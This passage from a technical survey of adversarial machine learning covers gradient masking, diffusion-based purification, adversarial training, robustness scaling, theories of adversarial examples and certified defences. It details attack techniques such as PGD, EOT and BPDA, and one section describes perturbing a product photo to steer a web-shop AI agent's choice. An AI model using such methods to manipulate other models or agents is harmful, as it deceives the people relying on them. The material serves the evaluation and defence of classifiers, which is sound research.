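| APGD with cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD images computed on an ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The last row is the clearest sign of masking. In the same transfer test, the reinforcement-learning network was 48.8% accurate on images computed from its own gradient, so an attacker did far better by ignoring that gradient.

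During PGD, successive gradients of this network tended to point in slightly opposite directions, as happens when an attack keeps jumping across a peak. APGD shortens its steps when progress stalls, which may be why it did almost as well as on the ordinary network. Zou and colleagues also credit the small size of the gradients, but their attack rescales every gradient to the same length, so size should matter little. The PGD test also looks weak, because its L2 budget of 7 amounts to changing every value in the image by about 32/255, which should leave an ordinary network with no accuracy.

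They accept that adversarial examples still exist and suggest adding adversarial training. The combined network kept 32.4% accuracy against Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. This gain looks real because Square Attack doesn't use gradients. But PGD on the combined network's own gradient still overstates its robustness about twofold. Its accuracy was 46.9% on those images and 22.6% on PGD images made from another adversarially trained network.

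### Purification by diffusion models

*Purification* means processing an input to remove a perturbation before classifying it. JPEG compression and blurring are simple forms. The hardest kind to evaluate uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of it at a time.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It first mixes noise into the input:

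x_t = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · noise.

Here δ is the attacker's change, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and fills in detail typical of natural images. The classifier receives only the final picture. Ideally, δ disappears along with the noise. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off in choosing the amount of noise. The attack survives if there is too little noise, but too much removes the object itself, and the model may restore a picture of something else.

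Such a defence is random and has a long chain of steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against it to vanishing or exploding gradients, randomness and high memory use.

A simple shortcut is to use BPDA with the identity function in place of the purifier when computing gradients, on the assumption that a purified image is close to the original. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that purification moved altered images further from the clean ones, increasing the average L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64.

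The identity also has the wrong derivative. When Liu and Wei held the random noise fixed, purification shrank the differences between similar images to about a quarter of their size. It shrank changes that make an image look unnatural and largely kept those that resemble natural variation. The identity treats both kinds alike, so an attack that relies on it probably wastes much of its budget on changes that the purifier removes.

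*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) compared attacks using BPDA with attacks using direct gradients on three purifiers. The direct-gradient attacks reduced two of them to 33.5% and 24.1% accuracy, well below what their designers had reported with BPDA, and the third to zero.

### What exact gradients cost

To calculate a gradient through the whole denoising process, a computer normally stores every intermediate result of every step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five steps of a 2-gigabyte model can take up 25 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, a hundred steps would need well over 400 gigabytes.

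DiffPure's designers used the *adjoint method*, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards in time, but gives only approximate gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) uses *checkpointing* to get exact gradients. The forward pass saves only the image and the random noise at each step. The backward pass works through the steps in reverse, recomputing each one from its saved image, calculating its derivative and discarding the intermediate results. The memory needed for network calculations stays the same however many steps there are. Each saved 256 × 256 colour image takes less than a megabyte.

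These attacks are slow. An attack with 100 steps, 20 random runs per step and 100 denoising steps per run calls the denoiser 200,000 times for one image, and checkpointing doubles that number. This may deter some attackers, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence isn't more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

Several groups have tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

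| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients (2022) | 70.6% |
| PGD and EOT with full gradients (2023) | 46.8% |
| APGD and EOT with checkpointed gradients (2026) | 42.8% |
| Attack with the random noise fixed and known | 16.8% |

Better gradients explain only part of the drop from 70.6%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found a flaw in how AutoAttack handles randomised defences. AutoAttack accepts an altered image as soon as it fools the defence once, even if the same image fails in most other runs. When the researchers ran the defence 20 times on each candidate image and kept the one it classified correctly least often, AutoAttack did about as well as PGD with EOT.

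The same flaw can make an attack look too strong. If each of 100 successive versions of an image fools the defence in only 5% of runs, a test that stops at the first error has a 99.4% chance of recording a success. The image it stops at would still fail in 95% of further runs. Du and colleagues therefore save the altered images and test them afterwards on 50 fresh runs.

DiffPure had passed one of the tests for masking. Square Attack did worse against it than AutoAttack, and *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* cited this as direct evidence that masking was not a problem. Later results show that such a test can prove little, because if neither attack suits the defence, the white-box attack can succeed more often than the black-box one and still be far too weak.

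### Does the randomness protect anything?

The gap between 42.8% and 16.8% depends on whether the attacker knows the random noise in advance. Liu and Wei count robustness as genuine only if it remains when the noise is known, and they find that this robustness increases with how strongly the purifier compresses differences between images. They attribute the rest to gradient masking that EOT cannot remove. The noise affects the purified image far more than the attacker's change does, with about 170 times the variance, so averaging over a few runs gives a poor estimate of the best direction.

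Another possible explanation is that no better direction exists. For example, a defence might choose at random between two classifiers. The input is a single number, currently 0, and the attacker can change it by up to 1.5. Classifier A is wrong about inputs of 1 or more, and classifier B about inputs of −1 or less. An attacker who knows which classifier is running can always fool it, but one who doesn't know can succeed only half the time, because no input fools both. Even a perfect search would do no better, so this isn't gradient masking.

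Whether to count this as robustness depends on what the attacker can do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* assumes the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the choices themselves. That seems fair, because a defender can draw new random numbers for every input, so they are much easier to keep secret than a model's weights. But an attacker who can resubmit the same image will soon get a favourable draw, after two attempts on average in this example.

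In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard, under which a purifier is effective only if it withstands both EOT attacks and attackers who know the randomness. They fix the noise in their own purifier in advance. Their standard is safer for a service that allows repeated attempts, but it would reject the two-classifier defence even where an attacker gets only one try.

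The purifier's robustness depends on whether some change within the budget fools it in most runs. Finding such a change proves that earlier attacks missed it. Failing to find one is stronger evidence of robustness when the search is wider, with more steps, more runs per step, different stand-ins and images computed on other models. If accuracy stops falling and unrelated attacks reach similar figures, the remaining accuracy is probably real. Only a mathematical guarantee could make this certain, and randomised smoothing provides one for some classifiers that add noise.

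There is evidence that such changes are common. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, images computed on one diffusion purifier fooled others 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255 and no access to the target purifier. A change that still works against a different purifier with different noise can't depend on a single favourable draw of the noise. However, the average includes simple filters and JPEG compression, and the attacker knew the classifier behind the purifiers.

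Nguyen and colleagues report the strongest recent result for a noisy purifier, 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet against AutoAttack at 4/255. Their purifier needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, which makes it practical to compute full gradients, and they say it doesn't rely on obfuscation. But they also conjecture that extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks", which comes close to describing masking. The figure also depends on whether their version of AutoAttack tested each image on more than one random draw.

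### Realistic reconstructions

Defenders also argue that a purifier works better if its output looks like a real photograph. Räber, Aczel and colleagues tested this in *Keep It Real* (2025) with purifiers that compress an image and then rebuild it. These purifiers use no randomness, so the uncertainty about random draws doesn't arise. One of them, CRDR, has a setting for realism. At the high setting, it invents plausible fine detail, such as the texture of leaves. This detail may cover up the attacker's changes, and it keeps the image similar to those the classifier learned from.

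They compared it with Hyperprior, a compressor that isn't designed to produce realistic images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under attacks with a budget of 8/255.

| How the attacker gets the gradient | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| Through the purifier | 78.7% | 23.9% |
| From the classifier alone, unaware of the purifier | 27.2% | 57.4% |
| BPDA with the identity | 3.2% | 50.8% |
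| BPDA with a network trained to imitate the purifier | 0.02% | 26.6% |

Hyperprior clearly masks its gradient. An attacker who doesn't know it exists does much better than one who differentiates through it, and doubling the second attacker's perturbation budget to 16/255 barely helps. Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, and the attack did no worse. Attacking through the imitation network, which provides a usable gradient, reduced accuracy to almost zero.

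For CRDR, the true gradient gives the strongest attack, as one would expect without masking. But the attacks in the table took only ten steps. Räber and colleagues increased the number of steps in a separate test on 5,000 images.

| PGD steps | CRDR, high realism, 4/255 | CRDR, high realism, 8/255 | CRDR, low realism, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 8.9% | 8.2% |
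| 400 | 19.2% | 6.5% | 7.7% |

At 4/255 the figures have nearly levelled off, so most of the remaining 19.2% may be real. At 8/255 they are still falling.

The high setting leads partly because it is more accurate on unmodified images, with 62.0% against 46.1%. But it also keeps more of its clean accuracy after 400 steps at 4/255, about 31% compared with about 17% for the low setting, so realism seems to help a little against small changes. Räber and colleagues base their claim that CRDR is comparable to diffusion purifiers on its ten-step result of 35.9%, which would probably be much lower in a longer test.

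### Purifying what an agent sees

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, check their own attack for convergence and gradient masking. Their target is an AI agent that looks at a web-shop page and has to choose the right one of five products. The attacker visibly alters the photo of a wrong product, by up to 64/255 per pixel, to make the agent choose it. The researchers use checkpointing to calculate exact gradients through the diffusion purifiers, and average over fresh noise at every step.

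| Purifier | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion, more noise in one region (DC-4) | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise elsewhere | 89.2% | 80.8% |

To check whether the attack had converged, Lin and colleagues tripled its 60 steps and added a restart on 20 pages. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for DC-4 and by 15 points for the purifier with one noise level, so the 50.8% in the table is probably too high. The 20 pages also seem to have been easy to defend. DC-4 was 97.5% accurate on them before the extra steps, compared with 57.5% overall, although the overall figure takes the worst of several attacks on each page. Extra steps might reduce accuracy more on harder pages.

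DC-4 was tested for gradient masking by attacking ten pages at three perturbation budgets. Its accuracy was 70% at 8/255, 70% at 16/255 and 75% at 24/255. Tripling the budget should have lowered accuracy, so the rise is one of the warning signs of masking. But the rise amounts to half a page, and ten pages are too few to tell masking from chance.

Accuracy was still 30% at 128/255, half the full brightness range. That would be suspicious for an ordinary classifier, but here accuracy need not fall to zero. The photo of the right product stays unchanged on the page, so even a perfect copy of it on the wrong product would leave the agent to choose between two equally good matches. Lin and colleagues treat all their results for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds. The highest, 80.8%, comes from a version they did not put through either check.

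## Training on attacks: what it gains and where it stops

*Adversarial training* changes the classifier itself. The defender attacks the network throughout training and trains it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. Two of the nine defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined in 2018 worked this way, and they were the only two whose claims held.

### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a problem with two layers:

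minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss on image x with label y, and S is the set of permitted changes, such as those with an L∞ size of at most 8/255. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If the inner maximum is close to zero for some image, no change in S can fool the network on that image. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the defender has to estimate it with the best attack they have the computing power to run, and a low loss under that attack doesn't guarantee that every other change in S will fail.

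For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained their network by repeating these steps.

1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, to raise the loss.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and calculate the weight gradient on them, using the original labels.
4. Change the weights slightly to lower the loss, and discard the altered images.

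The next time an image comes up, the attack starts from a new random point against a slightly different network.

A linear classifier with two features illustrates one round. It outputs +1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and −1 otherwise, and its current weights are (1, 2). A training example with the label +1 has features (1, 0.2), so its score is 1.4. With ε = 0.3, the worst change lowers both features by 0.3, to (0.7, −0.1), and the score falls to 0.5.

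Ordinary training on this example moves the weights in the direction (1, 0.2), which raises both weights. Adversarial training moves them in the direction (0.7, −0.1), which raises the first and lowers the second. With the logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, the new weights are (1.20, 2.04) after ordinary training and (1.26, 1.96) after adversarial training. The second feature is useful on unaltered data, but an attacker can reverse its sign because it is smaller than the budget, so adversarial training makes the classifier rely on it less.

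The third step leaves out how new weights would change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this omission for smooth functions when the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

### Why the inner attack has to be strong

Training lowers the loss only at the points the attack finds. FGSM can overshoot, as it did in the two-pixel example, and miss a point within the budget where the loss is much higher. Training a network on FGSM alone would not target the loss at that point. It could even reduce the training loss by bending the loss surface so that single steps overshoot.

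Mądry and colleagues saw this failure at large budgets. Networks trained on FGSM examples learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes. They did badly on unaltered images and had no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, where the loss is closer to linear, FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, so it is a reasonable attack to train on.

Testing a defence only with a weak attack overstates its robustness. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that tested its defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be that robust.

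The choice of attack still affects comparisons between adversarially trained networks. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested add-on modules that suppress or rescale a network's inner activations. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, with adversarial training alone, with CIFS, an earlier module, and with their module, A3.

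| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With CIFS | With A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.0% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.1% | 51.3% | 58.7% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.5% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| AutoAttack | 44.3% | 43.7% | 47.3% |

CIFS seems to add about two points under PGD, but it makes the network slightly worse under AutoAttack. A3's advantage shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.0, and an attack designed for the module might reduce it further.

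### Trading clean accuracy for robustness

Mądry's loss looks only at attacked images. TRADES, a widely used alternative from 2019, has one term for accuracy on the original image and another for consistency under attack. Its loss is

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ),

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, describe the second term as a regulariser that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness. The number β sets the balance.

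In a hypothetical two-class example, two networks both give the correct class a probability of 0.6 on the attacked image, but one is confident about the original image and the other is less confident.

| Network | Correct class, original image | Clean loss | Divergence | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| Cautious | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

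Mądry's loss would be the same for both networks. TRADES gives the confident network a lower loss when β is 1 and the cautious one a lower loss when β is 5. Both networks answer correctly here, but because the cautious network is less confident, it may misclassify a harder image even without an attack.

On RobustBench's public ranking, the TRADES network has a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 44.0% for Mądry's network of the same design. Its clean accuracy is lower, at 84.9% compared with 87.1%. The two networks also differed in other training details, so the change of loss function may not explain the whole difference.

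### The record on CIFAR-10

Mądry's network has kept 44% to 47% accuracy under strong attacks at 8/255. The table lists the best results on RobustBench since then, measured with AutoAttack and any stronger attack on record. WideResNet-70-16 is a 70-layer network, 16 times as wide as the basic version.

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training on PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
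| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Extra images, larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and its network still led the ranking in April 2026. An add-on called MeanSparse seemed to raise the same network's accuracy to 75.3%, but when testers attacked it with BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.1%, lower than without the add-on. The same happened to two other networks with MeanSparse, so its apparent gains probably came from gradient masking.

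Progress has been slower on CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 classes. The top model on RobustBench classifies 42.7% of them correctly under attack and 75.2% without an attack.

An attacker without the weights has a harder task, and how much harder depends on the surrogate model used to compute the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD images computed on an ordinarily trained copy of their network hardly affected the adversarially trained one, which classified 86.0% of them correctly, compared with 87.3% of unaltered images. Images computed on a second adversarially trained copy reduced its accuracy to 64.2%.

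### Separating data, size and compute

Most new records have combined several changes, but some entries on the ranking differ in only one respect. In one 2020 paper, training on extra images raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.1% to 65.9% and its clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%.

Network size also matters. A 2021 paper compared three networks trained with the same 100 million synthetic images. The smallest, a version of ResNet-18, reached 58.5%, WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.4%, and WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.1%. Size seems to help much less without extra data. Another method, which used no extra data, gained only 1.4 points when the network was changed from WideResNet-34-10 to WideResNet-70-16.

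Mądry and colleagues found that some very small networks could learn to classify ordinary digits but gave every image the same label when trained on PGD attacks. They attribute this to the more complicated boundary that robustness requires, since it must keep a whole neighbourhood of each image on the correct side, not just the image itself.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied data, size and compute together. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the results to

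L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better synthetic images lower B and E. According to the formula, N and D should increase at about the same rate when the images are good, and by this standard the 2023 record network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network (79 million weights instead of 267 million) on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their record was two points higher and took more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

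### A ceiling near 90%

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. That estimate assumes current training methods and is about four billion times the computation in the largest runs used for the fit, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations by their formula for training computation. The forecast is therefore stronger evidence that scaling alone would be slow than that the limit is exactly 90%.

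The researchers then compared their best network with people. The network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team labelled those images, then the unaltered versions. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every image that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%.

Some of the attacks changed what the picture showed. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because too few answers from people, or from GPT-4, matched the original label. About 39% of the invalid images fooled the network and most of the labellers into the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

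The human figure of 90.5% is much less precise than it looks, because it comes from three people who knew the project and who also mislabelled some of the unaltered pictures. More importantly, the attack was aimed at the network, and nobody searched for the changes that would confuse a person most. The figure is therefore not a human robust accuracy in the sense used for networks, and its agreement with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. The invalid images do show that a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change the content of such small pictures, so that the original label is no longer correct.

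### What robustness costs

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The first gap in the table is between the ten most robust models in each category and the median ordinary model trained without extra data. The second is the average gap over all robust models for which Bunzel had an ordinary result with exactly the same network design.

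| Images and budget | Clean accuracy of the ten most robust | Gap to median ordinary model | Average gap to same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 93.7% | −5.1 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 93.8% | −4.9 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 74.9% | −15.1 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 77.9% | −4.6 points | −8.5 points |

Losing five points of accuracy means about five times as many errors here, because ordinary models start with so few. The median ordinary model misclassifies 1.3% of CIFAR-10 images, and the ten robust ones misclassify 6.4%.

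Neither column measures the loss in clean accuracy exactly. The first compares models of different designs, and there are only 20 to 22 ordinary models for each of the two CIFAR collections. The second covers only 9 or 10 robust models in two of the four categories and includes many old ones. Many of the leading robust models also trained on millions of additional images, which would normally improve clean accuracy, so a comparison with equal data might show a larger loss.

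Better methods have reduced the loss of clean accuracy that comes from training on attacks. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose along with robust accuracy after 2019, and a system that mixes an ordinary network with a robust one reaches 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) also found in *Robust Alignment* that part of the loss does nothing for robustness. They identified training images so close to a boundary between classes that a change of 0.8/255 was enough to fool the network. Using weaker attacks on these images during training hardly affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy, but using weaker attacks on the other images made the network much less robust.

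Training on attacks also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues count it in forward passes, where one pass runs the network once on a batch of images. An ordinary training step is equivalent to about 3 forward passes, because the backward pass takes twice as much work as the forward one. With TRADES and ten steps of PGD, the attack takes 21 and the weight update another 6, for a total of 27, nine times as much as ordinary training. RobustBench lists three methods designed to make training faster, but they reach a robust accuracy of only 43% to 45%.

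### Changes outside the training set

The maximum in the training problem covers only the changes in S. A network trained on L∞ changes of up to 8/255 has not been trained on stickers, rotations or complete changes to a few pixels. Larger L∞ changes can also make it misclassify inputs. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when the attack's budget rose slightly above that value.

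The same network kept fairly good accuracy under L2 changes of up to 4.5. This budget would let an attacker turn 20 black pixels completely white, which is far beyond anything the network saw in training. Mądry and colleagues note that changes this large could confuse a person, and they tested them only with PGD. The high accuracy is therefore a reason to suspect that the attack was too weak, rather than that the network's protection carried over to L2 changes.

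Defenders of malware filters often cannot even write down S. Anderson and colleagues attacked a Windows malware filter, and retraining it on files that had evaded detection improved it only modestly.

### Why adversarial examples persist

Researchers disagree about why networks are so easy to fool, and the answer affects what might replace or improve adversarial training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gave an early explanation, that networks are too linear, so thousands of tiny changes that each push the score the same way add up to a large shift. This explains why one-step attacks succeed and why linear classifiers have the same weakness. It does not easily explain why repeated attacks work much better, an objection raised in the review of earlier theories in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). Training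 on FGSM would also have been enough if networks were close to linear within the budget.

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on features that predict the label well but that people don't notice. The second feature of the linear classifier above is an example, since it helps on ordinary data but an attacker can reverse it. In their best-known experiment, they altered images until a network gave a chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the images with that answer. For example, they labelled a picture of a dog "cat" if the network classified the altered picture as a cat. A new network trained only on these relabelled images could still classify ordinary pictures correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the new class.

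On this explanation, robust training lowers clean accuracy because it discards useful features. The explanation also fits the large benefit of extra data, if robust features are harder to learn. In a simplified statistical model by Schmidt and colleagues, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of input features.

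#### Superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that attackers exploit the overlap between features that a network stores in superposition. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the target, but raising all 50 by 0.1 adds 0.5. Ordinary inputs rarely activate so many at once, but an attacker can choose an input that does.

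Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack. The main exception was when a network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which made it temporarily more robust. Making features rarer also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the effect on vulnerability look smaller. In the other direction, adversarial training reduced superposition.

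For a real network, ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust networks, which they interpret as less superposition. In the last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered images did.

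The autoencoder result fits both this theory and the previous one, because a network that had discarded its fragile features would have fewer to store, which should also make its activations easier to reconstruct. The researchers could not change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness followed. If the theory is right, robust networks perform worse partly because they can store fewer features, which would help explain why they need to be larger.

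#### The size of the accepted set

Salvatore and colleagues define a class's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all possible images to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passes 90%.

To measure how many dimensions the samples spread over, they use the participation ratio,

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

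where λᵢ is the variance of the samples along the i-th of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is k. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, it was about 3,060.

The paper contrasts this with about 20 dimensions for natural images of a class, but that number comes from a different measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples. Using the participation ratio for both gives about 3,060 dimensions, against 10 for natural images. Using neighbour distances for both gives at least 500, against about 20. The gap is large by either measure, and it also appears in CLIP, where a string of random letters has an accepted set as large as that of "a photo of a bedroom".

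Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because a set with so many dimensions passes close to every image. They derive this for a toy model in which the accepted set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072, it falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has every dimension. A squared distance of 50 is still far outside the usual budget, though, since changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The toy model explains why more dimensions bring the set closer, but it does not show that real attacks should succeed.

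The theory predicts that the accepted sets of more robust networks have fewer dimensions and lie farther from random images. Both patterns appeared across 18 networks with robust accuracies from zero to 73.7%. Even the most robust network's sets had a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) of about 250, compared with 10 for natural images. Samples from nearly all the accepted sets looked like noise, except for a few classes with unusually low dimension in the most robust networks. In one network, the sets for deer, dogs and horses had ratios between 80 and 140, and their samples were recognisable.

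These results are correlations, and the sampling method may account for part of them. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the samples are still almost pure noise and so vary in nearly every direction. A robust network requires a much larger change, which leaves less of the original noise. The procedure itself therefore links the measured dimension to the distance. The 90% confidence threshold is also stricter for robust networks, whose confidence on real images they classify correctly is typically only 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks.

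None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension of its accepted sets, but Salvatore and colleagues suggest that new training methods could do this. If directly lowering the dimension made a network more robust without training on attacks, that would be much stronger evidence that high dimension is a cause of vulnerability, rather than low dimension being a by-product of robustness.

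## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A *certified defence* replaces adversarial training's search for harmful changes with a proof. For an input x and a distance ε, a *certificate* is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for x and every input within ε of it. The proof holds whatever the attacker knows, and it covers attacks not yet invented. By contrast, when an image withstands AutoAttack, we know only that four attacks failed on it.

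The proof for a linear filter takes one line. The invented filter with the score 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1 gives a malicious file with two scripts and four fonts a score of 1. If the attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the score can fall by at most 2.5ε, so the filter still blocks the file for any ε up to 0.4.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model can be robust without being certifiable, and certifiable without being robust. A neural network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier can always be certified, but only against tiny changes when an input is near its decision boundary.

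*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at the stated distance. The true robust accuracy is at least this high and at most the accuracy under any particular attack.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to get a certificate for a neural network is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which replaces every number in the network's calculation with a range. Take an invented network with two ReLU units,

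h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and let the correct class lead by m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the lead is 0.3. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, x₁ can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5. So h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. IBP combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives a lowest possible lead of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The lead might be negative, so there is no certificate.

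In fact, no permitted change fools this network. h₁ can be 0.8 only if x₁ is 0.5, and h₂ can be 0.4 only if x₁ is 0.7. IBP treats the two units as unrelated, so it allows a combination that can't occur. Within the budget, h₁ − h₂ always equals 2x₂, and the true lead never falls below 0.1. With a budget of 0.05, the IBP limit rises to 0.1 and IBP can certify the prediction.

The error grows with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Suppose the network has more layers, each of which adds and subtracts the previous layer's two units in the same way. The table shows results for the unit that adds, with the original budget of 0.1.

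| Layer | True range | IBP range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 to 2.8 | 1.2 to 4.0 |

By the fourth layer, the IBP range is 3.5 times as wide as the true one. On an ordinary deep network, the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that training can fix much of this. They took the worst logits that IBP allows, the lowest for the correct class and the highest for every other class, and trained the network to classify correctly even with those. The network's ranges become tight during this training. Computing them takes only two forward passes per input, according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*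 (2019).

Adversarial training may underestimate the worst loss it tries to minimise, while IBP training usually overestimates it. The best recent methods mix the two. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train a network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" on attacked images, and add the IBP loss with a small weight. As they reduced that weight, accuracy rose on clean and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed.

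### Tighter proofs and what they cost

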